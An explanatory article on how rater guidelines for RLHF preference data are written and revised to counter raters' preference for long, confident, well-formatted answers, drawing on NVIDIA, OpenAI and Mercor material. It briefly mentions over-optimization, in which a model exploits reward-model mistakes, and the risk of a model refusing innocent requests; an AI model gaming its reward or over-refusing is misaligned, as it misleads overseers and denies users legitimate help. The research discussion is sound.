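# Rewriting rater instructions to counter preferences for long, confident and well-formatted AI answers

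## How raters compare AI answers and who writes their instructions

Developers of AI chat systems pay raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, to judge which of a model's answers are better, and they use those judgments to train the model further. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters work from written instructions called guidelines. They usually produce preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better and often by how much. Audits of these judgments found that raters often favoured longer, more confident or better-formatted answers, sometimes over more accurate ones, and developers responded by rewriting the guidelines. How much new wording can change raters' judgments depends on the details of the task and on who runs it.

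### One rating task

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. The chip maker NVIDIA is a partial exception. Its *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 preference pairs and printed the guidelines used to collect them, so an outsider can follow a single task from start to finish.

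The rater sees a prompt, usually with some earlier turns of conversation, and two answers from two different models. The prompts come from logs of real people talking to chatbots. The rater first decides whether to skip the task. The guidelines list about ten reasons to skip one, such as a real person's address in the text, a request for medical advice, or a question that needs facts from after July 2024. The rater then scores each answer separately on several qualities and compares the two by choosing one of seven options. Six express a preference, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no 0. The seventh is for cases in which both answers are so bad that picking a winner is pointless.

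Suppose the prompt asks whether eggs take longer to boil in the mountains. Response 1 explains in two sentences that they do, because water boils at a lower temperature there. Response 2 wrongly says they take less time, in six paragraphs with headings. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, an entirely correct answer beats one with a major mistake by the widest margin, so the rater records −3. The rater also writes a reason of 10 to 50 words, which must open with a fixed formula ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") and may not contain vague statements or phrases like "I think that".

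Three to five raters do this independently for each pair. NVIDIA keeps the three verdicts that lie closest together, averages them and rounds to a whole number. It discards the pair if those three span more than two points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the paper on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives the example of a pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, which fails because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Verdicts of −1, −1 and 1 pass that filter, but their average rounds to zero, and NVIDIA leaves such pairs out of training.

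The scale has no option for "equally good". Wang and colleagues removed it to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look harder at small differences. Other designs allow ties. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, alongside an eight-point scale from early work at the AI developer Anthropic that has no tie. Forcing a choice probably gives surface features more influence, because a rater who finds two answers equally good must still choose, and length and layout are the easiest differences to see.

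The developer uses the raters' verdicts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. In the common Bradley-Terry form, training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward of the answer the raters chose, r₂ is the reward of the one they rejected, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that earn high rewards. The formula has no term for accuracy, so if raters keep choosing the longer answer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher rewards, and the chat model learns to write them.

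Wang and colleagues got better results when they multiplied the loss by the strength of the rater's preference, from 1 to 3, so one "much better" verdict weighed as much as three "slightly better" ones. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work reduced the whole scale to a choice of winner before training.

### The developer, the vendor and a text that keeps changing

Many developers hire a data vendor, a firm that recruits, trains and manages raters for them. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA wrote the guidelines and two vendors supplied the raters: Scale AI for English prompts and for code, and Translated for 13 other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

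In Lambert's account of such a purchase, the buyer and vendor agree on the instructions after signing a contract. The instructions are intricate documents that cover many corner cases and priorities. The data then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer who finds a fault in the instructions halfway through often cannot pause the work and resume it later.

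Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a vendor's advice to its customers, recommends revising the guidelines while raters work, because raters find ambiguities that nobody foresaw. It suggests collecting their questions in a shared spreadsheet, where the vendor and the customer settle each one and then add the answer to the guidelines. If the answers stay in a chat channel, people who join later struggle to catch up. Mercor also advises numbering every version (1.0, 1.1, 2.0) and recording which version the rater used for each finished task. Otherwise a reviewer may penalise a rater for something the guidelines allowed at the time, and the developer may train on verdicts that follow a rule it has since dropped. The second risk is more serious for a developer that has just stopped rewarding long answers, because verdicts from before and after the change look identical without a version number.

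The vendor's own training may also affect how raters apply the instructions. In HelpSteer3, the verdicts of Scale AI's raters cluster at −2 and 2, while those of Translated's raters cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts Translated's raters judged may have been easier, which would make the answers differ less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of chatbot conversations. Neither explanation fits NVIDIA's other data well. Scale AI also supplied the raters for the earlier HelpSteer2 comparisons, whose verdicts cluster in the middle, and HelpSteer3's coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their verdicts are strong. The cause is unknown, so anyone comparing verdicts before and after a change of wording would have to keep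 the vendor and the prompts the same to learn much from the difference.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name two kinds of guidelines for raters, prescriptive and descriptive. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it. Under descriptive guidelines, raters report their own opinions, so the data resemble a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind inherently better. A social media company training a moderation model needs raters to apply its content policy, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs raters' honest views. They criticize dataset makers for often not choosing between the two, because the resulting data neither capture a range of beliefs in a usable way nor encode one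 belief consistently.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a clear example of the descriptive approach. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how preferences differ between people by asking 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four answers according to their own opinion, not an external rubric. The instructions told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", to disregard what the company or anyone else might value, and to ignore influences such as news articles and social media trends. The project had at least ten raters judge each of 2,582 prompts in order to record disagreement.

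If one of those raters likes long answers with plenty of headings and picks them every time, that rater has done exactly what Meta asked. The project removed people who failed attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, but it had no basis for marking a preference as wrong. A preference counts as an error only against a standard outside the rater, and only prescriptive guidelines supply one. A rule such as "Give no credit for extra length" would contradict an instruction to be honest about what you like, but it fits in a list of criteria, and a reviewer can then send back a verdict that breaks it.

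Raters can apply an outside standard other than correctness or general quality. In *CommunityBench* (2026), raters read a profile of a Reddit forum and chose the answer that better matched that community's persona, in both its opinions and its style, including its slang and emotional intensity. They had to choose on this basis even if they disliked the forum's style.

Instructions can create a preference for long answers as well as discourage one. A Mercor document includes sample instructions for people who write training answers, a job related to comparing them. Its table of dos and don'ts lists "Provide detailed, thoughtful responses" as a do and "Give short, unhelpful answers" as a don't, and its example of a bad response to a question about photosynthesis is a single informal line. The document's grading rubric penalizes needless detail, but someone who learns mainly from the examples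 could reasonably conclude that short answers are unhelpful.

No guidelines cover everything, and Röttger and colleagues point out that raters must fill the gaps with personal judgment. Biases can also persist where the guidance is explicit. NVIDIA deliberately lets raters choose "slightly better" when the difference is "a matter of personal preference". Lambert adds that many biases lie outside the criteria anyone thinks of giving to raters. He regards verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect and correct during training than a bias like flattery. That is a reason to correct them in training and leave the guidelines alone, though the raters' verdicts would remain as skewed as before.

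### Measuring agreement

Prescriptive guidelines set one standard, so two raters who apply them should mostly reach the same verdict. Inter-rater agreement measures how often they do. Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement under prescriptive guidelines calls for action, because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Under descriptive guidelines, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

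Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people choosing at random between two answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each picked each option as often as they do overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

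For example, two raters, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose Response 1 on 45 pairs and both choose Response 2 on 35, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.80. Only Ana chooses Response 1 on 15 of the other pairs, and only Ben does on the remaining 5, so Ana chooses Response 1 on 60 pairs in total and Ben on 50. By chance, they would both choose Response 1 on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of pairs and Response 2 on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each rater instead chose Response 1 on 90 pairs and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would rise to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa would fall to about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

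Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for larger groups of raters, to measure how guidelines affect agreement. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached a kappa of 0.20, although they agreed on 74 percent of labels. Raters who used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech reached 0.78. Raters who got that same question with only a short definition reached 0.15, no better than the group giving their personal feelings, so the gain came from the detail in the guidelines. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes more judgment than giving a tweet a yes-or-no label, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

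NVIDIA's agreement figures need more care because they rise sharply when disagreeing verdicts are removed. NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa, which penalises a clash between −3 and 3 far more heavily than one between −1 and 1. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured a moderate 0.489 on the raw verdicts. Keeping the closest three verdicts and dropping the widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an overall verdict of zero raised it to 0.878. The 0.890 they report for HelpSteer3 also comes after filtering. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the agreement is due to the raters.

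Even an unfiltered kappa doesn't detect a bias that raters share, such as a preference for long, confident or well-formatted answers. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, which is Response 1 in half the pairs and Response 2 in the other half. They agree on every pair, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 1.

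## What raters were found to reward: length, confidence and formatting

Agreement rates can't reveal a bias that raters share, so researchers had to compare the raters' verdicts with independent measures, such as word counts or an expert's list of errors. Most of the studies below date from 2022 to 2024 and used answers from models that developers have since replaced. They explain why developers rewrote their guidelines, but they are weaker evidence of how raters judge answers today.

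### Length

OpenAI (2022) described the length preference in its November 2022 post introducing ChatGPT. Its raters, whom it called AI trainers, had ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI admitted that the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this partly to over-optimization, in which training pushes a model so hard toward high rewards that it exploits the reward model's mistakes. It also blamed the raters' preferences, writing that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". OpenAI gave no figures, and its wording leaves open whether the longer answers really covered more.

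In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer in a pair was also the longer one in public datasets. In WebGPT, where people judged 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, it was the longer one 55.7 percent of the time. The share was higher in two datasets without paid raters. It was 59.6 percent in Stack, where upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site decided the winner, and 63.1 percent in RLCD, where a model wrote both answers and its prompt fixed in advance which one counted as better. The datasets differ in too many ways to show that raters are less biased than upvotes or prompts, but raters' preference for longer answers in WebGPT was modest.

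Raters' small preference for longer answers grew in training. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the WebGPT pairs and had it score eight answers to each prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model picked the raters' preferred answer only 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for a rule of always choosing the longer answer. The preference grew because length was one of the few regular patterns in the raters' choices that the model could learn easily.

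Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, looked at 14 commonly used preference datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Hu and colleagues interpreted this as a length bias in human labelling, but their own descriptions of the datasets support that interpretation for only a few of the 14.

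| Where the preferences came from | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People | WebGPT; SHP (preferences among answers that people wrote on Reddit); LMSYS Arena (labelled "human preference" in its name) |
| A model, at least in part | Anthropic HH Golden (GPT-4 supplied the preferred answers); Policy 1.4b (a reward model set the labels); ElixLatent (built around GPT-4) |
| Comparison of human and ChatGPT answers | HC3 |
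| Hu and colleagues name no labeller | HelpSteer; Preference700K; PreMix; UltraFeedback; Argilla; Prometheus 2; Combined |

The 14 datasets also overlap. Argilla is a refined version of UltraFeedback, and PreMix and Combined merge other collections. In Anthropic HH Golden, the preferred answers may be longer because GPT-4 writes at length, not because raters favored longer answers. The 14 datasets do show that length bias was widespread in the data developers trained on, but the WebGPT figure is better evidence that people caused it.

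### Whether longer answers are simply better

A count of this kind can't show that raters made a mistake, because the longer answer may be better, for example by including a step that the shorter one left out. Hu and colleagues also say that length is a problem only when it adds nothing to the answer.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, plotted raters' quality scores against word count. Scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, then fell. Raters marked more factual errors in the shortest and longest answers. This suggests that raters reward length only up to a point, but the answers also differed in other ways, so the plot can't separate the value of extra words from that of extra content.

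Hu and colleagues tested the effect of answer length on human raters. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test set, under instructions to be concise or detailed. Then 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models compared each answer with a reference answer, also by GPT-4. Five people judged each pair, and the left-right order was random. The concise answers averaged 112 words, the detailed ones 488, and the usual GPT-4 reference about 365. Against the usual reference, concise answers won 10.8 percent of comparisons and detailed answers 61.6 percent. When GPT-4 was the judge, concise answers won 16.0 percent, so in this test people marked down short answers more than GPT-4 did.

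The researchers then replaced the reference with a GPT-4 answer whose length fell in the same 200-word band as the answer being tested. The win rate rose to 29.6 percent for concise answers and fell to 56.0 percent for detailed ones. Matching for length removed a little under half of each win rate's gap from 50 percent. Length may still explain some of the remaining gap, because references in the shortest band averaged 146 words, about a third more than the concise answers. Real differences in quality may also explain some of it, since an answer that has to be brief leaves things out.

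The result was less clear for the open models Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. With the same procedure, matching for length barely changed the win rate of their concise answers (from 5.7 to 7.2 percent for Llama, and from 9.2 to 8.6 percent for Qwen). Both models were compared with GPT-4, and a concise answer from a weaker model may simply have been worse.

Five trained raters also checked GPT-4's longer answers for padding. They scored 250 answers, in five length bands of up to 1,000 words, for redundancy, confusion and vague content on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The averages stayed below 2 in every band, although redundancy rose slightly with length. So people who preferred these long answers were mostly not rewarding obvious filler. However, these answers came from a strong model that had been told to fill a given length, and raters in an ordinary project see many answers from weaker models.

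The experiments suggest that people favour longer answers, and that part of this preference disappears when length is held roughly equal. None of the studies measured how much of the remaining preference is justified. People can also prefer a shorter answer when the question calls for one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges chose the shorter one.

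### Confidence

The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from two experiments by Hosking and colleagues. They began by drawing up ten types of error that any answer should avoid:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow the prompt's format or length requirements
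- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the prompt
- self-contradiction

They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and split them into two groups with no overlap. One group marked each type of error as present or absent. The other scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, so its scores show what people reward without being told what to reward. Röttger and colleagues would call this second group's instructions descriptive. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models or taken from existing human-written references.

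Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Each weight estimated how far the score dropped when an error of that type was present. Six types had some effect. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller effects. The four types with no estimated effect each appeared in under 1 percent of answers, so the regression had little data on them.

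The regression could only include errors that the first group had noticed, and the second experiment showed how many they missed. Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 new answers, using hidden instructions to change the tone. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another for an authoritative, persuasive answer from someone very knowledgeable. Two more changed the complexity, one asking for words suitable for a child and the other for an expert's technical language. A baseline version had no such instruction. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each error type to estimate the true error rates.

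The table gives the percentage of answers in which raters and researchers marked an error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Tone of answer | Factual error, raters | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

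Raters thought the hesitant answers were the least accurate and the authoritative ones the most accurate, but the researchers found the reverse. Raters marked factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the hesitant answers, about a fifth of the researchers' rate in the baseline answers, and less than a tenth of it in the authoritative ones. The hesitant answers also received the lowest overall scores of the five versions, and the authoritative ones scored slightly above the baseline.

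This is strong evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but it has some weak points. If the researchers' 300 checks were spread evenly, each version got about 60, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their judgments were not strictly unbiased. The hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but it makes it harder to explain why raters marked more errors in them.

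Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which, since answers may sound more assertive because they are good. But answers did not need a confident tone to score well. Cohere's Command 52B earned quality scores similar to those of Meta's Llama 2 13B while sounding less assertive.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) conclude that raters dislike expressions of doubt but don't prefer expressions of certainty. They searched four preference datasets for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They expected strengtheners to be more common in preferred answers, but found them in 2.72 percent of preferred texts and 2.95 percent of rejected ones. Weakeners appeared in 4.47 percent of preferred texts and 5.02 percent of rejected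 ones. In direct comparisons, people chose texts with weakeners 8 percent less often than texts with strengtheners and 9 percent less often than plain texts.

These differences are small, and the phrases are rare. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so its verdicts may not all be human. The finding still fits with that of Hosking and colleagues, because an answer with no marker of certainty already sounds confident. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90 percent of the openings with strengtheners and nearly 90 percent of the plain ones, but chose to look up about 90 percent of those with weakeners. A rater who only avoids hedged answers therefore ends up choosing confident ones.

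Raters may have a good reason to avoid hedges. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their certainty, 53 percent of the confidently worded answers were correct, against 32 percent of the hedged ones. A rater who can't check the facts and picks the confident answer will therefore be right more often than not. Zhou and colleagues did not check which of the hedged answers in the preference datasets were accurate, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds there.

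A better test would hold accuracy fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out the order an unbiased judge should follow, with ties allowed between the first three: a correct plain answer, a correct hedged one, a wrong hedged one and, at the bottom, a wrong plain one. Placing wrong hedged answers above wrong plain ones matters most, because the hedge warns the reader. Zhou and colleagues found that people can use such warnings. In a 50-round game with feedback, where confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, players learned within about 20 rounds to trust the confident answers and look up the hedged ones. They made the right choice 97 percent of the time overall.

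*One Bias After Another* applies this test to reward models, and every model tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained a hedge. This is recent evidence that the bias against hedging persists in models trained on preference data. It is only indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can learn the bias from other models' judgments or exaggerate a slight human preference, as happened with length.

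### Polish and formatting

Hosking and colleagues' complexity instructions offer some evidence about how raters respond to polish. Answers in technical language scored slightly higher overall than the baseline, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with quality. The raters' preference was partly justified, because the researchers found factual errors in 18.6 percent of the complex answers and 25.0 percent of the simple ones. Raters barely noticed that difference, marking errors in 4.4 percent of the complex answers and 5.1 percent of the simple ones.

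Raters did worse at spotting repetition. The researchers marked it in 15.2 percent of the complex answers and 10.5 percent of the authoritative ones, while raters marked it in 3.2 and 1.2 percent. The gap was much smaller for the baseline answers, at 5.1 and 3.2 percent. Repetition is a common form of padding, so an expert tone seems to make padding harder to notice. A guideline that tells raters to give no credit for padding will help only if they see it.

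Hosking and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. People usually preferred the human answer, but they chose ChatGPT's 39 percent of the time, even though 52 percent of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference for ChatGPT's answers to their verbose and chatty style.

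The effect of headings, bullet points and bold type is harder to judge from this work. When Hosking and colleagues asked about formatting, they meant whether an answer met the prompt's own requirements, such as a requested length. Hu and colleagues list formatting among the influences they did not explore. Neither team showed raters the same text with and without headings. The two answers in such a planted pair differ in only one feature, so any preference must come from that feature. Another approach is to estimate the effect of style statistically across many verdicts and subtract it. In the work described here, the case against formatting rests mostly on the idea that it affects raters in the same way as length and polish, because they can see it at once.

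### Why a quick look wins

Here, a shortcut is a feature that a rater can judge quickly and that usually accompanies the quality the rater is supposed to judge. Raters can see length and tone at a glance, but to find a factual error they have to pick out a claim, doubt it, look for a reliable source and compare the two. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. Those raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. If each answer contained ten checkable claims, that would leave about eight seconds per claim, without counting the time needed to read the answers. Raters who gave only an overall score earned 30 pence per pair and would have spent less than a minute and a half on each.

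Payment per pair also encourages quick decisions, because a rater who goes by first impressions finishes more pairs in an hour. First impressions often lead to the right choice, since longer and more confident answers are often better. They mislead raters when the answer that looks better is less accurate, and those are the pairs on which a developer most needs a correct verdict.

Agreement between raters followed the same pattern. Measured by Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Refusals are easy to recognise, but two raters who check different claims may reach different conclusions about accuracy.

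Carelessness explains only part of this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of each quality. If length or a confident tone creates a good first impression, raters would also see fewer errors in a long, confident answer.

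The instructions can shift that impression a little. Some raters marked errors from a list before giving an overall score, and in almost every case their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of raters who had never seen the list. The order of the models also changed, though the gaps were small. Raters without the list put Falcon 40B ahead of MPT 30B, 3.79 to 3.76 on average, while raters who had just checked for errors put MPT ahead, 3.77 to 3.66. Raters had marked irrelevant material in 6.9 percent of Falcon's answers and 2.2 percent of MPT's, and a failure to follow the requested format in 5.0 and 1.1 percent. They marked factual errors more often in MPT's answers, 5.6 percent against 4.2. The list made raters stricter, but mainly about faults they could see without looking anything up.

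## Putting correctness first in the order of criteria

An order of criteria ranks the qualities of an answer so that the higher one decides when two conflict. Raters need this ranking as well as a list of errors, because the list doesn't show which fault matters more when each answer has a different one. Without a ranking, each rater decides alone how to weigh a factual error against a fuller explanation or a clearer layout. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, whose raters had no such order, factual errors lowered the overall score far less than refusals did. Developers revising guidelines have to settle the order early, because rules on length or formatting need a place in it.

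### InstructGPT's two orders

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they compared the finished models in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

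Ouyang and colleagues did not use the evaluation order in training because it would have required "difficult design decisions" about refusals. They left those decisions to future work. If harmlessness came first, labelers would reward the model for declining some requests. The acceptable level of risk differs between applications, so OpenAI would probably want customers to be able to adjust what the model refuses. A model trained to refuse might also start turning down innocent requests.

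These reasons explain why harmlessness ranked low in training, but they hardly explain why truthfulness did. Labelers can prefer a true answer to a false one without rewarding refusals, except where the honest answer is that the model doesn't know. The paper treats truthfulness and harmlessness as a pair and gives no separate argument for ranking truthfulness below helpfulness. It also leaves open how much the order mattered. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions affect the data labelers produce.

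The paper prints an excerpt from the final-evaluation instructions, which told labelers how to handle a clash. In most cases they had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They could reverse this only if three conditions held together:

- one answer was much more helpful than the other
- that answer was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

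When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, and marked a tie if the task didn't make clear which one that was. For borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

The exception is reasonable, since a trivial error shouldn't rule out an excellent answer. But it is also the easiest way for surface features to influence the verdict again. A long, orderly answer can easily look much more helpful, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition protects accuracy only if the labeler notices the error and judges it serious, and raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments missed most factual errors in confidently worded answers.

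Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler structure in a separate task, where labelers ranked continuations of sentences that might be rude or offensive. If all the continuations were plausible, toxicity decided the ranking, even when the more toxic one was slightly more plausible. Guidelines that put correctness first could work the same way, with raters setting aside any answer that has a serious error and then choosing the most helpful of the rest. Raters could probably judge whether an answer has a serious error more consistently than they could weigh "much more helpful" against "only slightly less truthful", but small differences in accuracy would no longer count.

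### A vendor's template

The training order still appears in material that vendors offer to customers. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template, raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". The template makes no exception for serious errors or high-stakes topics, but raters must explain any trade-off they made. In its example, the rater ranks a more accurate but somewhat harmful answer above a less accurate and less harmful one. The example covers only the two lower criteria, so it doesn't show raters how to rank an answer that looks helpful but is wrong.

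Ranking helpfulness first makes more sense in Mercor's setting than it would elsewhere. In one version of the workflow, raters write prompts in their own area of expertise, so they know what they wanted and have a fair chance of spotting errors. However, the template defines accuracy as including "all relevant information", so a longer answer can also score higher on accuracy by covering more. It also describes the project as an attempt to learn which responses people prefer, which Röttger and colleagues would call a descriptive aim, and that fits poorly with a fixed ranking of criteria. The template's best safeguard is its written explanations, because a reviewer can see when a rater has traded accuracy for something else. The template is a starting point for customers, and it doesn't show what any particular developer told its raters.

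### How NVIDIA's order changed

NVIDIA published its guidelines with three successive datasets, so readers can follow how its order of criteria developed. The earliest guidelines had no such order. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 200 raters score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One aim was to stop models from learning to prefer long answers just for their length. Raters never compared two answers, so the guidelines didn't need to resolve conflicts between them. Raters still had to decide how far an error should lower the helpfulness score.

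The scores suggest that the raters gave errors a lot of weight. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. But the same rater gave all five scores, so a good first impression could have raised several of them together, as Hosking and colleagues suspected had happened with their own raters.

HelpSteer's correctness criterion also covered more than factual accuracy. In a worked example for raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one answer copies a single sentence from it. The sentence is faithful to the passage, but the answer scores 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it doesn't do the task.

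For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the separate scores and added a comparison of the two answers. In the comparison, raters had to resolve trade-offs between criteria in favour of the higher-ranked one. They also had to search the internet when unsure whether an answer was correct. HelpSteer3 ranks the criteria in a different order.

| Rank | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
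| 1 | Instruction following | Overall helpfulness |
| 2 | Correctness | Correctness and completeness, including instruction following |
| 3 | Formatting | Coherence and clarity, including formatting |
| 4 | Clarity | Verbosity |
| 5 | (none) | Complexity |

In HelpSteer3, verbosity and complexity normally affect the ranking directly only when the answers tie on everything else. This order matches the strength of the correlations in the first dataset, though Wang and colleagues don't give that as the reason. Formatting, previously a separate criterion, became part of clarity.

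Neither order puts factual accuracy alone at the top. HelpSteer2-Preference ranks it after instruction following. Suppose a prompt asks for five inventions by a certain engineer, and one answer lists five, two of them fictitious, while another lists four real ones. On a strict reading, the first answer wins because it meets the request for five. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues put both qualities under correctness and completeness, which they said should take priority. They listed instruction following before factual accuracy but did not state that it outranks accuracy, so the rater has to judge which failure is worse.

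The HelpSteer2-Preference paper includes four worked examples from the guidelines, and none covers a conflict between the top two criteria. In the example for "much better", the prompt asks for a list with lower-case letters as markers. The losing answer uses capitals and claims that exercise increases oxygen emissions. It fails both criteria, so a rater would reach the same verdict whichever came first. The full guidelines contain more examples.

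### Weighing errors by their impact

The most helpful rule for such cases, new in HelpSteer3, requires raters to judge the overall impact of an answer's violations rather than their number. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. Response 1 names Spain as the winner, on 13 July in Munich, and Response 2 names England, on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so Response 1 contains two mistakes and Response 2 contains one. Response 1 still ranks higher because the user asked about the winner. In the printed example, both answers are mistakenly labelled "Response 1" where their mistakes are counted, so raters must work out from context which has only one.

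HelpSteer2-Preference told raters to give a prompt's core instructions more weight than its minor ones, and HelpSteer3 applies the same idea to factual errors. InstructGPT similarly asked raters which of two flawed answers was more likely to cause harm.

The impact rule has mixed effects on long answers. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with four contains 0.2. Counting errors would therefore penalise long answers even when their mistakes were trivial. The impact rule removes that penalty, which is fair when the extra material is useful. But it is lenient towards padding, because a mistake in a paragraph the user didn't need has little impact. HelpSteer3 raters have to mark such a paragraph down as irrelevant, under coherence and clarity.

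The rule is also harder to apply than counting errors, because raters have to judge what the user mainly wanted and what would happen if the user relied on the error. Two careful raters can differ on both.

### One conflict worked through

Suppose a user asks how to jump-start a car with a flat battery. Response 1 correctly gives the steps in five short lines. Response 2 fills a page, with headings, safety checks and advice on what to do if the engine still won't start. Almost all of it is right, but one step is to run the red cable from the positive terminal of one battery to the negative terminal of the other, which can damage both cars.

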